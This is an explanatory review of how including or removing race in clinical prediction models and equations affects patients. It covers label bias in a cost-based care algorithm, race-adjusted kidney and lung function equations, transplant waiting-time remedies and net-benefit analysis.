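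Medical measurements can also act as proxies. *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024) examined models that measure how far a person's brain structure departs from that of a reference population. The resulting scores predicted self-reported race well above chance, even though one of the models did not include race. *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (Abdalla, James and colleagues, 2026) describes how race can also enter a model through another input that was already race-corrected, such as a kidney or lung measurement from an older formula. Deleting the race column leaves that correction in place.

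### Prediction without causation

In the example of the two districts, group membership determined risk. The same group risks could arise if membership had no effect and only the district mattered. Suppose conditions in the north give everyone there a risk of 13.6%, while everyone in the south has a risk of 5.6%. Because 80% of B and only 5% of A live in the north, the average risk is still 12% in B and 6% in A.

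A model that uses race but not the district would give race the same weight in both cases. The weight shows that race helps to predict the disease, but not why. If the district is the real cause, the model's predictions are right for each group on average but wrong for individuals. A member of B in the south gets a prediction of 12%, more than twice the true risk. A model that includes the district predicts everyone's risk correctly, and adding race would not change its predictions.

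The difference matters for prevention, because improving conditions in the north would reduce the disease only if those conditions cause it. It also affects whether developers can leave race out of a model. Khor and colleagues cite clinical models in which researchers replaced race with other factors and kept the same accuracy in each group. In their own study, they attribute the higher recurrence rates in minority groups to systemic racism and call including race a practical but short-term solution.

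### Records of unequal quality

Including race can also correct for poor data. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, most of whom had joined the study through community health centres. About 69% were Black and the rest were white. The researchers predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years from predictors that included family history of the disease.

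Doctors treat family history as a warning sign, but patients do not always know it and doctors do not always ask. Black participants had slightly higher rates of colorectal cancer than white participants, but were less likely to report a relative with the disease (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% compared with 4.4%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

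A race-blind model has to give family history the same weight for everyone. In Zink and colleagues' race-blind model, family history raised the predicted odds of cancer by 26%, which was too little for white participants and too much for Black participants. The model also underestimated Black participants' risk overall. When the researchers added race and let the weight of family history depend on it, calibration improved in both groups. The share of Black participants in the half of the sample with the highest predicted risks rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, so both models predicted poorly who would get cancer.

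Zink and colleagues argue that underreporting of family history is an important contributor to these results, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If Black participants had merely failed to report some affected relatives, those who did report one should still have had a higher risk. The estimate for Black participants is imprecise and compatible with an increase in the odds of up to 29%. If a family history really raises the odds by 74% in both groups, underreporting alone could reduce the apparent increase to 29% only if almost half of the Black participants without a reported family history actually had one. Mistaken reports of cancer in relatives, or differences in screening, could also weaken the link.

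The race-adjusted model fits these patients better whatever the cause, but the cause matters for deciding what to do next. Taking more careful family histories could eventually make the adjustment unnecessary, but only if poor reporting is the problem. The adjustment also relies on the study having recorded cancers accurately. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help when a model learns from a biased outcome.

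### Cost as a stand-in for need

Label bias is systematic error in the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known medical case. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes were meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm, which did not use race, predicted the next year's medical costs.

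Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The scores predicted costs almost equally well in both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings confirmed the difference.

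The discrepancy arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients were insured, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in healthcare. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs.

In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but their decisions reduced the disparity only a little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had been random among patients with similar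 scores.

Adding race to the algorithm would probably have achieved little, because its predictions already matched actual costs closely in both groups. Changing the outcome it predicted had a much larger effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, all without race, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predictions from each.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
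|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The developer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers tried an outcome that combined health with cost, again without using race, the excess fell by 84%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later used a different measure and also found a difference between Black and white high-risk patients when the outcome was cost, but none when it was chronic conditions.

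### When more information makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a predictor can make a model less accurate about the true outcome when the recorded outcome is systematically wrong. Developers often assume that an extra predictor can only help, since a model can give a useless one little weight. The paper's main example is crime, with arrests as the recorded outcome. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. That person is more likely to be arrested again, but has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there lead to the same number of arrests. If where people live has little effect on how often they offend, adding the district to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime.

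In their simplest result, Y is the true outcome, Y′ is the recorded one, Z is the variable under consideration and X stands for the other predictors. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives a lower mean squared error on the true outcome whenever

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs.

In words, among people who are otherwise alike, Z is associated with a higher true outcome but a lower recorded one, or the reverse. The same holds if Z has no such association with the true outcome but still changes the predictions.

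This can apply to race in medicine. In one example, 20% of patients in racial group A and 30% of otherwise similar patients in group B have a disease. Group B makes up one fifth of the patients. Doctors record every case in A but miss some in B.

| Share of B's cases recorded | Recorded risk in B (race-aware prediction) | Race-unaware prediction | True risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 22% | 30% |
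| 80% | 24% | 20.8% | 30% |
| 50% | 15% | 19% | 30% |

If doctors record 80% of the cases in B, adding race brings the prediction for B closer to the truth, even though the records are biased. If they record only half, B appears healthier than A, and adding race lowers a prediction that was already too low. The effect reverses at two thirds, where the groups look equally healthy.

Testing the models against the same records would not reveal the problem, because the race-aware model would appear perfectly calibrated in both groups in every row of the table. Leaving race out does not fix the problem either, because the race-unaware prediction of 19% is still far below 30%.

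Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to a synthetic version of Obermeyer's data that preserves patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one using all the available information and the other using current health but not past costs or demographic details. The simpler model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and selected more Black patients. Because the researchers removed past costs and demographic details together, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from leaving out race.

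### Predicting hospital admissions

In an emergency department, adding race to a model had the opposite effect on minority patients from the one Khor and colleagues found. Licoppe, An and colleagues used 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department between 2011 and 2019 in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026). They trained a small neural network to predict hospital admission from each patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, urgency, and time and mode of arrival, then trained the same network with race added.

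Including race in the model hardly changed its overall performance. The AUROC was 0.8381 without race and 0.8388 with it, and accuracy was the same, but the distribution of errors across groups changed.

| | Admission rate | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.829 | 0.821 |
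| Asian | 31.1% | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.899 | 0.911 |
| Other | 30.4% | 0.584 | 0.552 | 0.904 | 0.916 |
| Black | 28.6% | 0.535 | 0.432 | 0.886 | 0.929 |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.943 |

In the test data, adding race to the model made it fail to flag about 735 more of the Black patients whom the hospital admitted. It also wrongly flagged about 774 fewer Black patients who were not admitted, so its accuracy for Black patients rose slightly.

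The cause is again averaging. Black and Hispanic patients had the lowest admission rates, so a model without race predicted higher rates for them than the records showed. Adding race lowered the predicted probability of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for white patients. When Licoppe and colleagues gave every group equal weight, the average moved away from the white admission rate, so the increase for white patients grew to 3.2 points and the reductions for Black and Hispanic patients shrank. In the colorectal cancer study, minority patients had higher recorded risks, so adding race raised their predictions instead.

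Whether the lower predictions are an improvement depends on whether past admissions measure need. Some of the difference could be medically justified. Groups may come to the emergency department with different problems, and a few vital signs and a short complaint cannot capture every difference in severity. But factors other than illness can also affect the decision to admit. Licoppe and colleagues mention insurance, income, doctors' implicit bias and the ability to take time off work. The data do not show whether a patient refused admission or a doctor chose not to offer it.

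If the hospital admitted too few Black and Hispanic patients in the past, the model with race copies that pattern more closely. The sensitivity figures would then understate the damage, because some of the false alarms it appeared to eliminate would have involved patients who needed a bed. Researchers could check this by following patients the hospital sent home. If Black patients returned seriously ill or died more often than white patients with similar predictions, past admissions probably understated their need.

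Licoppe and colleagues advise against using race in models of this kind without first assessing its effects, and suggest that it may be better suited to auditing a model than to making predictions. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that those who publish medical data identify outcomes with a high risk of bias. Its examples include proxies such as cost, and outcomes that depend on individual discretion, which would cover hospital admissions.

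### Demographic details in language models

In a regression, race has a weight that researchers can inspect. A large language model reads a description of the patient, and a mention of race or sex may affect its answer differently from case to case. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, then repeated each question with an opening phrase that described the patient as a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. The rate was lowest, at 16.0%, for MedGemma 27B, a medical model that also answered the most questions correctly.

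A fifth of the answers changed, but race or sex may not have caused all of those changes. If the question's opening did not give an age, the added phrase described the patient as 45 years old, even when the case concerned a newborn. Purkayastha and colleagues therefore call the experiment a stress test rather than a clean test of cause and effect. Models can also answer differently when someone repeats a question. Some changes may be correct, since a patient's sex can be relevant to a diagnosis, but no clinician checked the results. The six models included small and older ones, such as GPT-4o mini, so the rate may differ for the strongest current models.

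*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used doctors' notes to predict type 2 diabetes. Systems based on language models behaved inconsistently across demographic groups, even when given demographic details. A specialised neural network that did not explicitly use those details was generally fairer. But the researchers had matched patients with and without diabetes by age, sex and race in the test data. This made it easier to compare performance between groups, but removed most of the information that demographic details could offer about who had diabetes. The study therefore cannot show whether those details would improve predictions among ordinary patients.

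### When inclusion corrects an error or copies one

With enough data, a race-aware model predicts each group's recorded risk, and a race-unaware model predicts an average across groups. Adding race therefore improves predictions for a group when the group's recorded risk is closer to its true risk than the average is. If the recorded risk is further from the truth, adding race reproduces an error in the records. The same test applies to sex and age. For example, if doctors often missed a disease in women, a model that uses sex could predict that women rarely have it.

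Khor and colleagues identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of care, which may contain errors. If the records missed more recurrences among minority patients than among white patients, the true gap would be wider than the measured one, and adding race would still move the predictions in the right direction. If they missed more among white patients, part of the measured gap would be due to those errors. Khor and colleagues do not know which group, if either, had more missed recurrences.

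Developers need evidence from outside the training records to tell these cases apart. Obermeyer and colleagues had blood tests and diagnoses to compare with costs. Where such data are too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in a smaller sample, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to show whether adding a variable helps. When that is impossible, they recommend testing how the choice to include the variable would change under a range of plausible assumptions about the missing outcomes.

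Even with accurate outcomes, adding race can make predictions worse if a group is very small or a hospital often records race wrongly.

Developers sometimes need group membership to correct errors in the recorded outcome. If they find that doctors recorded only half of the cases in group B, they can correct the group's risk from 15% to 30%, but only if they know which patients belong to it.

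## Race adjustment in kidney and lung function tests

Kidney and lung equations help doctors assess how well a patient's organs work now, whereas risk models predict events, such as heart attacks, that researchers can later check for. A kidney equation estimates kidney function from a blood test that reflects it only indirectly. A lung equation gives the result expected from a healthy person, which doctors compare with the patient's result. A race term in either equation changes how ill the same patient appears. Both kinds of equation long included race, and both made Black patients look healthier than white patients with the same test results.

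### Why creatinine needs an equation

The standard measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, scaled to a standard body size. Young adults normally have a GFR above 90, and people whose GFR falls below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant. A clinic can measure GFR directly by injecting a substance and tracking how quickly it leaves the blood, but this is too slow and costly for routine care. Laboratories therefore measure creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter more slowly.

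The level also depends on how much creatinine the body makes. When it is stable,

blood creatinine ≈ creatinine produced per minute / GFR.

A muscular person and a frail person with the same GFR have different creatinine levels. Equations use age and sex partly as stand-ins for muscle mass, and the first widely used one, from 1999, also used race. It raised the GFR estimate for Black patients by 21%, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls that claim a misconception unsupported by evidence.

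The equation that replaced it in 2009, called CKD-EPI, lowered the factor to 1.159. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, it is

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69 gets an estimate of 18.0 without the factor and 20.9 with it. In the United States, adults start earning waiting time for a kidney when their GFR is 20 or less or they start dialysis, according to Poff's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (2022). A hospital can register a patient earlier, but the patient earns no time until then. With this creatinine level, a white man would therefore start earning time as soon as he registered, but a Black man would not.

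Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient qualified only when his estimate before multiplying by the race factor fell to 20 / 1.159, or 17.3. If that estimate was falling by two points a year, he would qualify about 16 months later than a white patient with the same results.

### The 2021 equation and its errors

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended removing race. Lesley Inker and colleagues published a version of CKD-EPI without it, which for the same man is

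estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

They re-estimated all the weights instead of just deleting the factor, so the result is a compromise between the groups, like the race-unaware predictions in the previous section. The man's estimate is now 19.1, whatever his race. Estimates fell for Black patients and rose slightly for everyone else. A white man of 50 whose old estimate was 19.5 now gets about 20.7 and has to wait longer to qualify.

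Inker and colleagues compared the equations with directly measured GFR in people whose data they had not used to build them.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

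The 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, and the 2021 equation underestimates it by about the same amount. The 2021 equation is also less accurate than the old one for other patients. By this test, the race factor was too large, but leaving race out widened the difference between the two groups' errors from 3.2 points to 7.5.

The participants had a wide range of kidney function, so the errors near a GFR of 20 may be smaller. But errors for individuals can be much larger than the median errors. Inker and colleagues counted an estimate as acceptable if it was within 30% of the measured value, which means anywhere from 14 to 26 for a patient with a measured GFR of 20. With each equation, up to 15% of people in either group had estimates that were more than 30% off.

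Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate kidney function depends on the decision. An estimate that is too high delays a transplant referral. One that is too low can bring a referral forward, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose or withhold a drug that the patient could safely take.

### Giving back waiting time

About 92,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney in October 2025, roughly 27,000 of them Black, according to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025). The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the waiting list, banned race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022. The ban did not restore the waiting time Black patients had already lost, so from January 2023 the OPTN required every kidney transplant programme to search its Black candidates' records. If a patient once had a race-based estimate above 20 and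 a race-neutral one of 20 or less, waiting time now starts on the date of those estimates, even if the patient registered years later. In an example from Poff, a candidate's estimate is 22 with the race factor and 19 without it.

Some members of the OPTN's committees wanted to exclude patients who had qualified by starting dialysis. They argued that late referral affects patients of every race and that the equation may not have caused the delay in these cases. The committees included dialysis patients because the race factor could have contributed to a late referral, but each patient needs an old laboratory result that shows the difference.

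The main evaluation compared transplant rates before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received credit between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years each and a total of 51,061 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then fell by 0.1 per 1,000 each month, but the rate among other candidates fell just as fast, so Black candidates kept their gain relative to the others. *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney by the end of the study.

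Moving one patient up a waiting list moves others down. If every additional kidney for a Black patient had come from someone else on the list, the transplant rate among other candidates would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The researchers instead estimated a rise of 0.6, which was not a significant change. Some doctors concluded that the policy did not disadvantage other patients, but Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, cautions in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) that more kidneys became available in the same years. Without the policy, other patients might have received some of them.

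Fewer than a third of Black candidates received credit. Some of the rest had no kidney diagnosis until their kidneys failed, so no earlier blood test exists. For others, a test probably exists but the hospital could not find it. Obayemi and colleagues followed the search for these tests at Northwestern Medicine, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. Of 274 Black patients on the list for review, 109 gained between one month and 21 years of waiting time. For 104 others, staff found no qualifying result in the hospital's records. The remaining 61 had died, left the list or already received a transplant. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a national study in which the share of candidates who received credit also varied between centres.

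The remedy therefore works best for people who saw doctors regularly before their kidneys failed. Khazanchi suggests that it may leave people who became ill quickly and had no earlier tests slightly worse off. The OPTN has removed race from the estimate but still needs it to identify the people whom the old estimate delayed. Programmes assess only candidates whom they have registered as Black, and race is often recorded wrongly in hospital records, as the Michigan study of children's records showed. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) sets out a proposal that programmes document how they confirm each candidate's race.

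### Cystatin C and drug doses

A blood test for cystatin C can replace much of the race adjustment. Cells throughout the body release this protein, and its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. A 2012 equation that combined the two tests raised estimates of kidney function for Black patients by 8%, half as much as the equation using creatinine alone. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation using both tests was more accurate than one using either alone, and its errors differed less between Black and other participants. Cystatin C is also imperfect, because obesity, inflammation and steroid drugs can raise it.

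In 2024, KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney guidelines, advised against using race to estimate GFR. It recommended estimating GFR from both creatinine and cystatin C where cystatin C is available.

Doctors and pharmacists also use kidney function to set drug doses, often with the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which is almost fifty years old and came from a study of 249 white men. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several US pharmacy organisations called for the 2021 CKD-EPI equation to replace it. For dosing, the estimate has to reflect the patient's actual body size:

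GFR for dosing = estimated GFR × body surface area / 1.73.

An estimate of 50 becomes 64 for a large patient with a surface area of 2.2 square metres.

Cockcroft-Gault has no race term, although the foundation presents replacing it partly as a move to race-free medicine. The stronger reasons for the change are that researchers have checked the newer equation against measured GFR and that it suits modern creatinine tests. Errors in the newer equation will affect prescribing. If it underestimates a Black patient's kidney function, the patient may receive too little of a drug that the kidneys clear.

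### What counts as normal lung function

In spirometry, a patient breathes out as hard as possible into a device that measures the volume of air in the first second (FEV1) and in the whole breath (FVC). Tall people and young adults have larger lungs, so a doctor can't interpret a volume without something to compare it with. A reference equation predicts the volume for a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. The doctor can then express the patient's result as a percentage of the prediction, or check whether it is below the lower limit of normal, which only 5% of healthy people fall below. If healthy values follow a bell curve,

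lower limit of normal = predicted value − 1.645 × standard deviation.

In an invented example, a Black patient has an FVC of 3.0 litres, the standard deviation among healthy people is 0.5 litres, and the two equations predict different values.

| | Equation for Black patients | Equation for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted FVC | 3.6 litres | 4.0 litres |
| Patient's result as a share of the prediction | 83% | 75% |
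| Lower limit of normal | 2.8 litres | 3.2 litres |
| Verdict | Normal | Below normal |

The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published race-specific equations in 2012. James Diao, a physician who studies clinical algorithms, explains in *#14 James Diao*, a podcast episode by Pierson and Gibert, how the GLI formed its groups. It collected data from many countries and merged populations with similar results. It grouped much of North America, western Europe and the Middle East as "Caucasian", and separated north-east from south-east Asia. Data from the Indian subcontinent fitted no group and were too few to form one, so the GLI left them out.

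In 2022 the GLI published GLI Global, a single equation that is a weighted average of the race-specific equations. The American Thoracic Society recommended it the following year. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that "race neutral" means only that doctors no longer choose an equation by race. The weighting keeps the largest group from dominating the average, whereas the largest group did dominate the race-unaware risk models in the previous section. Compared with the old equations, GLI Global sets a higher standard for Black patients and a lower one for white patients.

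### Who gains and who loses

In 2024 Diao and colleagues estimated the effects of a complete switch to GLI Global in the United States. They applied both sets of equations to data from a national health survey and scaled up the results.

| Change under GLI Global | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volumes without obstructed airflow | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
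| Moderate to severe rating for medical impairment | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Lung function too low for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

In all, 12.5 million people might gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. The firefighting figures cover adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, most of whom will never apply to be firefighters. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023) found that, among patients whom doctors had tested, GLI Global raised the severity rating for 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it for 19.3% of white patients. Very few patients in either group moved in the opposite direction.

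A worse lung function result can help a person in some ways and harm them in others. With race-neutral equations, about 216,000 Black veterans could receive higher disability payments, in most cases by $2,000 to $4,100 a year, while about 150,000 white veterans could lose similar amounts. But a Black applicant for a firefighting job is more likely to fail the medical, and may pay more for insurance. In another study, surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient when they saw race-neutral results. Some patients would therefore lose a chance of a cure, while others would avoid an operation that was riskier than it appeared under the old equation.

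Removing race adjustment would have had a small effect on lung transplants for most patients. On the 2020 US waiting list, Asian and Black candidates would have moved up 21 places on average, or about four days, and Hispanic and white candidates would have moved down about four places, or one day. The largest individual gain was 150 places. A new system for ranking candidates does not use spirometry, although lung function still affects who gets onto the list.

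Diao and colleagues found that the two sets of equations predicted illness almost equally well, which makes the reclassifications harder to judge. For later lung disease, hospital stays, death and other outcomes, the chance of ranking a pair of people correctly never differed by more than about one percentage point. But a ranking does not determine where to set the threshold for disease. With the threshold at the lower limit of normal, GLI Global identified more of the Black participants who had or developed most of these problems, but also more of those who did not. Among white and Hispanic participants, it identified fewer of both.

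Diao told Pierson and Gibert that an equation should include race only if doing so brings a substantial benefit, and that it did not for lung function. According to Mass General Brigham, the American Medical Association changed its impairment rating guides, which affect workers' compensation, after researchers argued against using race in lung tests.

### What race had stood in for

Medical schools often teach that Black people have longer legs and shorter trunks than white people of the same height, and that equations based on standing height therefore overestimate their normal lung capacity. Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, tested this and other explanations with a method they call ARC. They studied healthy non-smokers aged 40 to 80, with 156,526 from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 3,367 from NHANES,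 the US national health survey. They measured the gap in FVC between Black and white participants, then added one variable at a time to see how much the gap shrank.

| | UK Biobank | NHANES |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after adjusting for age and sex | 871 mL | 687 mL |
| Explained by standing height | 17% | 5% |
| Further share explained by sitting height | 8% | 26% |
| Still unexplained | about 75% | about 70% |

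Black participants in NHANES were on average slightly taller than white participants but 2.3 cm shorter when seated. This difference in proportions explained only part of the gap in lung function between the two groups. Among Hispanic participants, standing height alone explained the whole difference from white participants.

Once the researchers had included body measurements, adding income, education and exposure to smoke or dust explained almost nothing more about racial differences in lung function. Without those measurements, social factors accounted for 6% to 8% of the differences in UK Biobank and 10% to 38% in NHANES. These findings do not rule out social causes. The data described people's circumstances as adults, but lungs develop in childhood, when pollution and poor nutrition can do lasting damage. Growing up in poverty can also affect the length of a person's trunk and legs,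 so some of the difference explained by sitting height may have social causes.

Shah and colleagues then built equations from the UK Biobank data and tested them on other participants. Adding sitting height and waist circumference reduced the average error for Black participants by 13% in UK Biobank and 24% in NHANES, compared with the researchers' own version of GLI Global. When they also added race, the remaining error for Black participants fell by 40% in UK Biobank, so race still provided a good deal of information that the body measurements did not. In NHANES, the error fell by less than 1%.

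The NHANES result may not show that two measurements can replace race. Some participants had no recorded sitting height, and the researchers filled the gaps with a model that used race. The race effect also came from British data and may not have suited Americans. It raised the prediction error for Hispanic participants by 22% to 36% in the equations based on body measurements. UK Biobank has no Hispanic category, so the equations treated them as "Other".

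Immigration status and waist circumference, two of the possible replacements for race, have problems too. Immigration status improved predictions for Black participants in UK Biobank, but 70% of them were immigrants, compared with 4% of white participants, so it probably acted partly as a proxy for race. In NHANES it raised the error for Hispanic participants from 0.38 to 0.55 litres. Waist circumference changes over a person's life, and if excess weight restricts someone's breathing, an equation that adjusts for waist size could make the reduced lung function look normal.

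### When the adjustment is justified

The main argument for a race term is accuracy, since an equation without one averages over groups that may differ. This argument is strongest for kidneys, because the equation's estimates can be checked against measured GFR, the rate at which the kidneys actually filter blood. That comparison does not depend on how healthy the participants were. Where creatinine is the only test available, a well-estimated race term could bring the two groups' average errors closer together. However, the 2009 factor was too large, and hospitals that can measure cystatin C have much less reason to use race.

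An equation's accuracy against measured values proves much less for lungs than for kidneys. Doctors already know the patient's measured lung volume and use the equation to decide whether it is healthy. The equation is based on people with no symptoms or diagnosed disease, but polluted air or poor nutrition in childhood may have damaged some of their lungs. If this damage was more common among Black participants, a race-specific equation treats it as normal for Black patients, a problem that resembles label bias.

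In the invented example, the equations' predictions for a healthy Black patient differed by 0.4 litres. If trunk length causes the whole difference, 3.6 litres is the right standard and the patient with 3.0 litres is probably well. If childhood pollution causes it, 4.0 litres is right and the patient has impaired lungs. In both cases, the race-specific equation would better predict the lung volumes of apparently healthy Black people, so we cannot use its accuracy to decide which explanation is correct.

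Comparing lung volumes with later illness is a better test. If low volumes were harmless in Black patients, Black patients with low volumes should outlive white patients with the same volumes. But research cited in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* found that low lung function is similarly associated with mortality across racial groups. Other studies it cites suggest that race-specific equations lead doctors to underestimate COPD and overlook emphysema in Black patients. This evidence favours a common standard for detecting disease, though it does not show that GLI Global sets the lower limit correctly.

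Diao thinks social and environmental causes are more likely than body shape to explain the gap, but acknowledges that the data are weak. If body shape explains part of it, clinics can measure sitting height directly. This would also help white patients with short trunks and avoid lowering the standard for Black patients with long ones. Explaining the rest will require studies that follow children as their lungs grow.

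## From predicted risk to treatment: how much the variable changes for patients

A Black patient whose estimate was close to the cut-off of 20 could lose more than a year of waiting time because of the race factor in the old kidney equation. The factor made no difference to a transplant for a patient whose estimate was 90 with it and 78 without it. Measures of calibration don't separate these cases, because they include every error, whether or not it changes a decision. To learn how much a demographic variable matters to patients, researchers have to estimate how many decisions it changes and how much each change helps or harms the patient.

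### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the gains and costs of acting on a model's predictions on one scale. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, use a simple version. Intervening on someone who has the disease, or will develop it, brings a benefit of 1. Every intervention costs c, which covers its price, its side effects and burdens such as time off work. Treating a person with the disease is therefore worth 1 − c, treating a person without it is worth −c, and doing nothing is worth 0. For a patient with risk r, the average value of treatment is

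r(1 − c) − (1 − r)c = r − c.

Treatment is worthwhile when r is greater than c, so the best decision threshold equals c. This is the rule from the first section, with B = 1 − c and H = c. If experts have chosen a threshold of 7.5% because benefits and costs balance there, c is 0.075, and treating one person who needs it is worth as much as the cost of about 13 treatments. Many medical papers divide the result by 1 − c, which gives

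net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients and t is the threshold.

The harm to a patient from a wrong decision is the difference between their true risk and the treatment threshold. In these hypothetical cases, the threshold is 7.5%, and a model without race gives each patient a pooled prediction.

| True risk | Pooled prediction | Error | Treated? | Loss |
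|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7.2% | 4.8 points | No, but should be | 0.045 |
| 8.5% | 7.3% | 1.2 points | No, but should be | 0.010 |
| 6% | 7.2% | 1.2 points | No, correctly | 0 |
| 30% | 18% | 12 points | Yes, correctly | 0 |

The patient with a true risk of 12% loses 0.12 − 0.075 = 0.045 units by going untreated, and the patient at 8.5% loses 0.010. The largest error in the table causes no loss, because that patient's risk is far above the threshold with either figure.

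The patients at 6% and 12% are the 800 members of group A and the 200 members of group B from the earlier example of averaging over groups. At a threshold of 7.5%, nobody gets treated under the model without race. Adding race gets group B treated, for a gain of 90 units per 10,000 patients. At a threshold of 7%, everyone gets treated under the model without race. Adding race spares group A an unnecessary treatment, for a gain of 80 units per 10,000. At 5% everyone gets treated under both models, and at 15% nobody does, so adding race gains nothing.

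### Three diseases, with and without race

Coots and colleagues applied this calculation to cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. For each disease, they started with a model that used race and was recommended by US guidelines or health agencies. Their data on cardiovascular disease and breast cancer came from NHANES for 2011 to 2018. For lung cancer, they used the National Lung Screening Trial, which enrolled about 54,000 people at high risk between 2002 and 2004. About 90% of the participants were white, so the researchers reweighted the data to match the US population by age, sex and race.

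To predict risk without race, they used the existing models instead of fitting new ones. They calculated each person's risk four times, as if the person were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and averaged the results, weighting each by the probability that someone with the same other characteristics belonged to that group.

Few of the errors in the averaged predictions affected a decision. The predictions underestimated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer and Hispanic people's risk of lung cancer. White people's predictions hardly changed for any of the three diseases.

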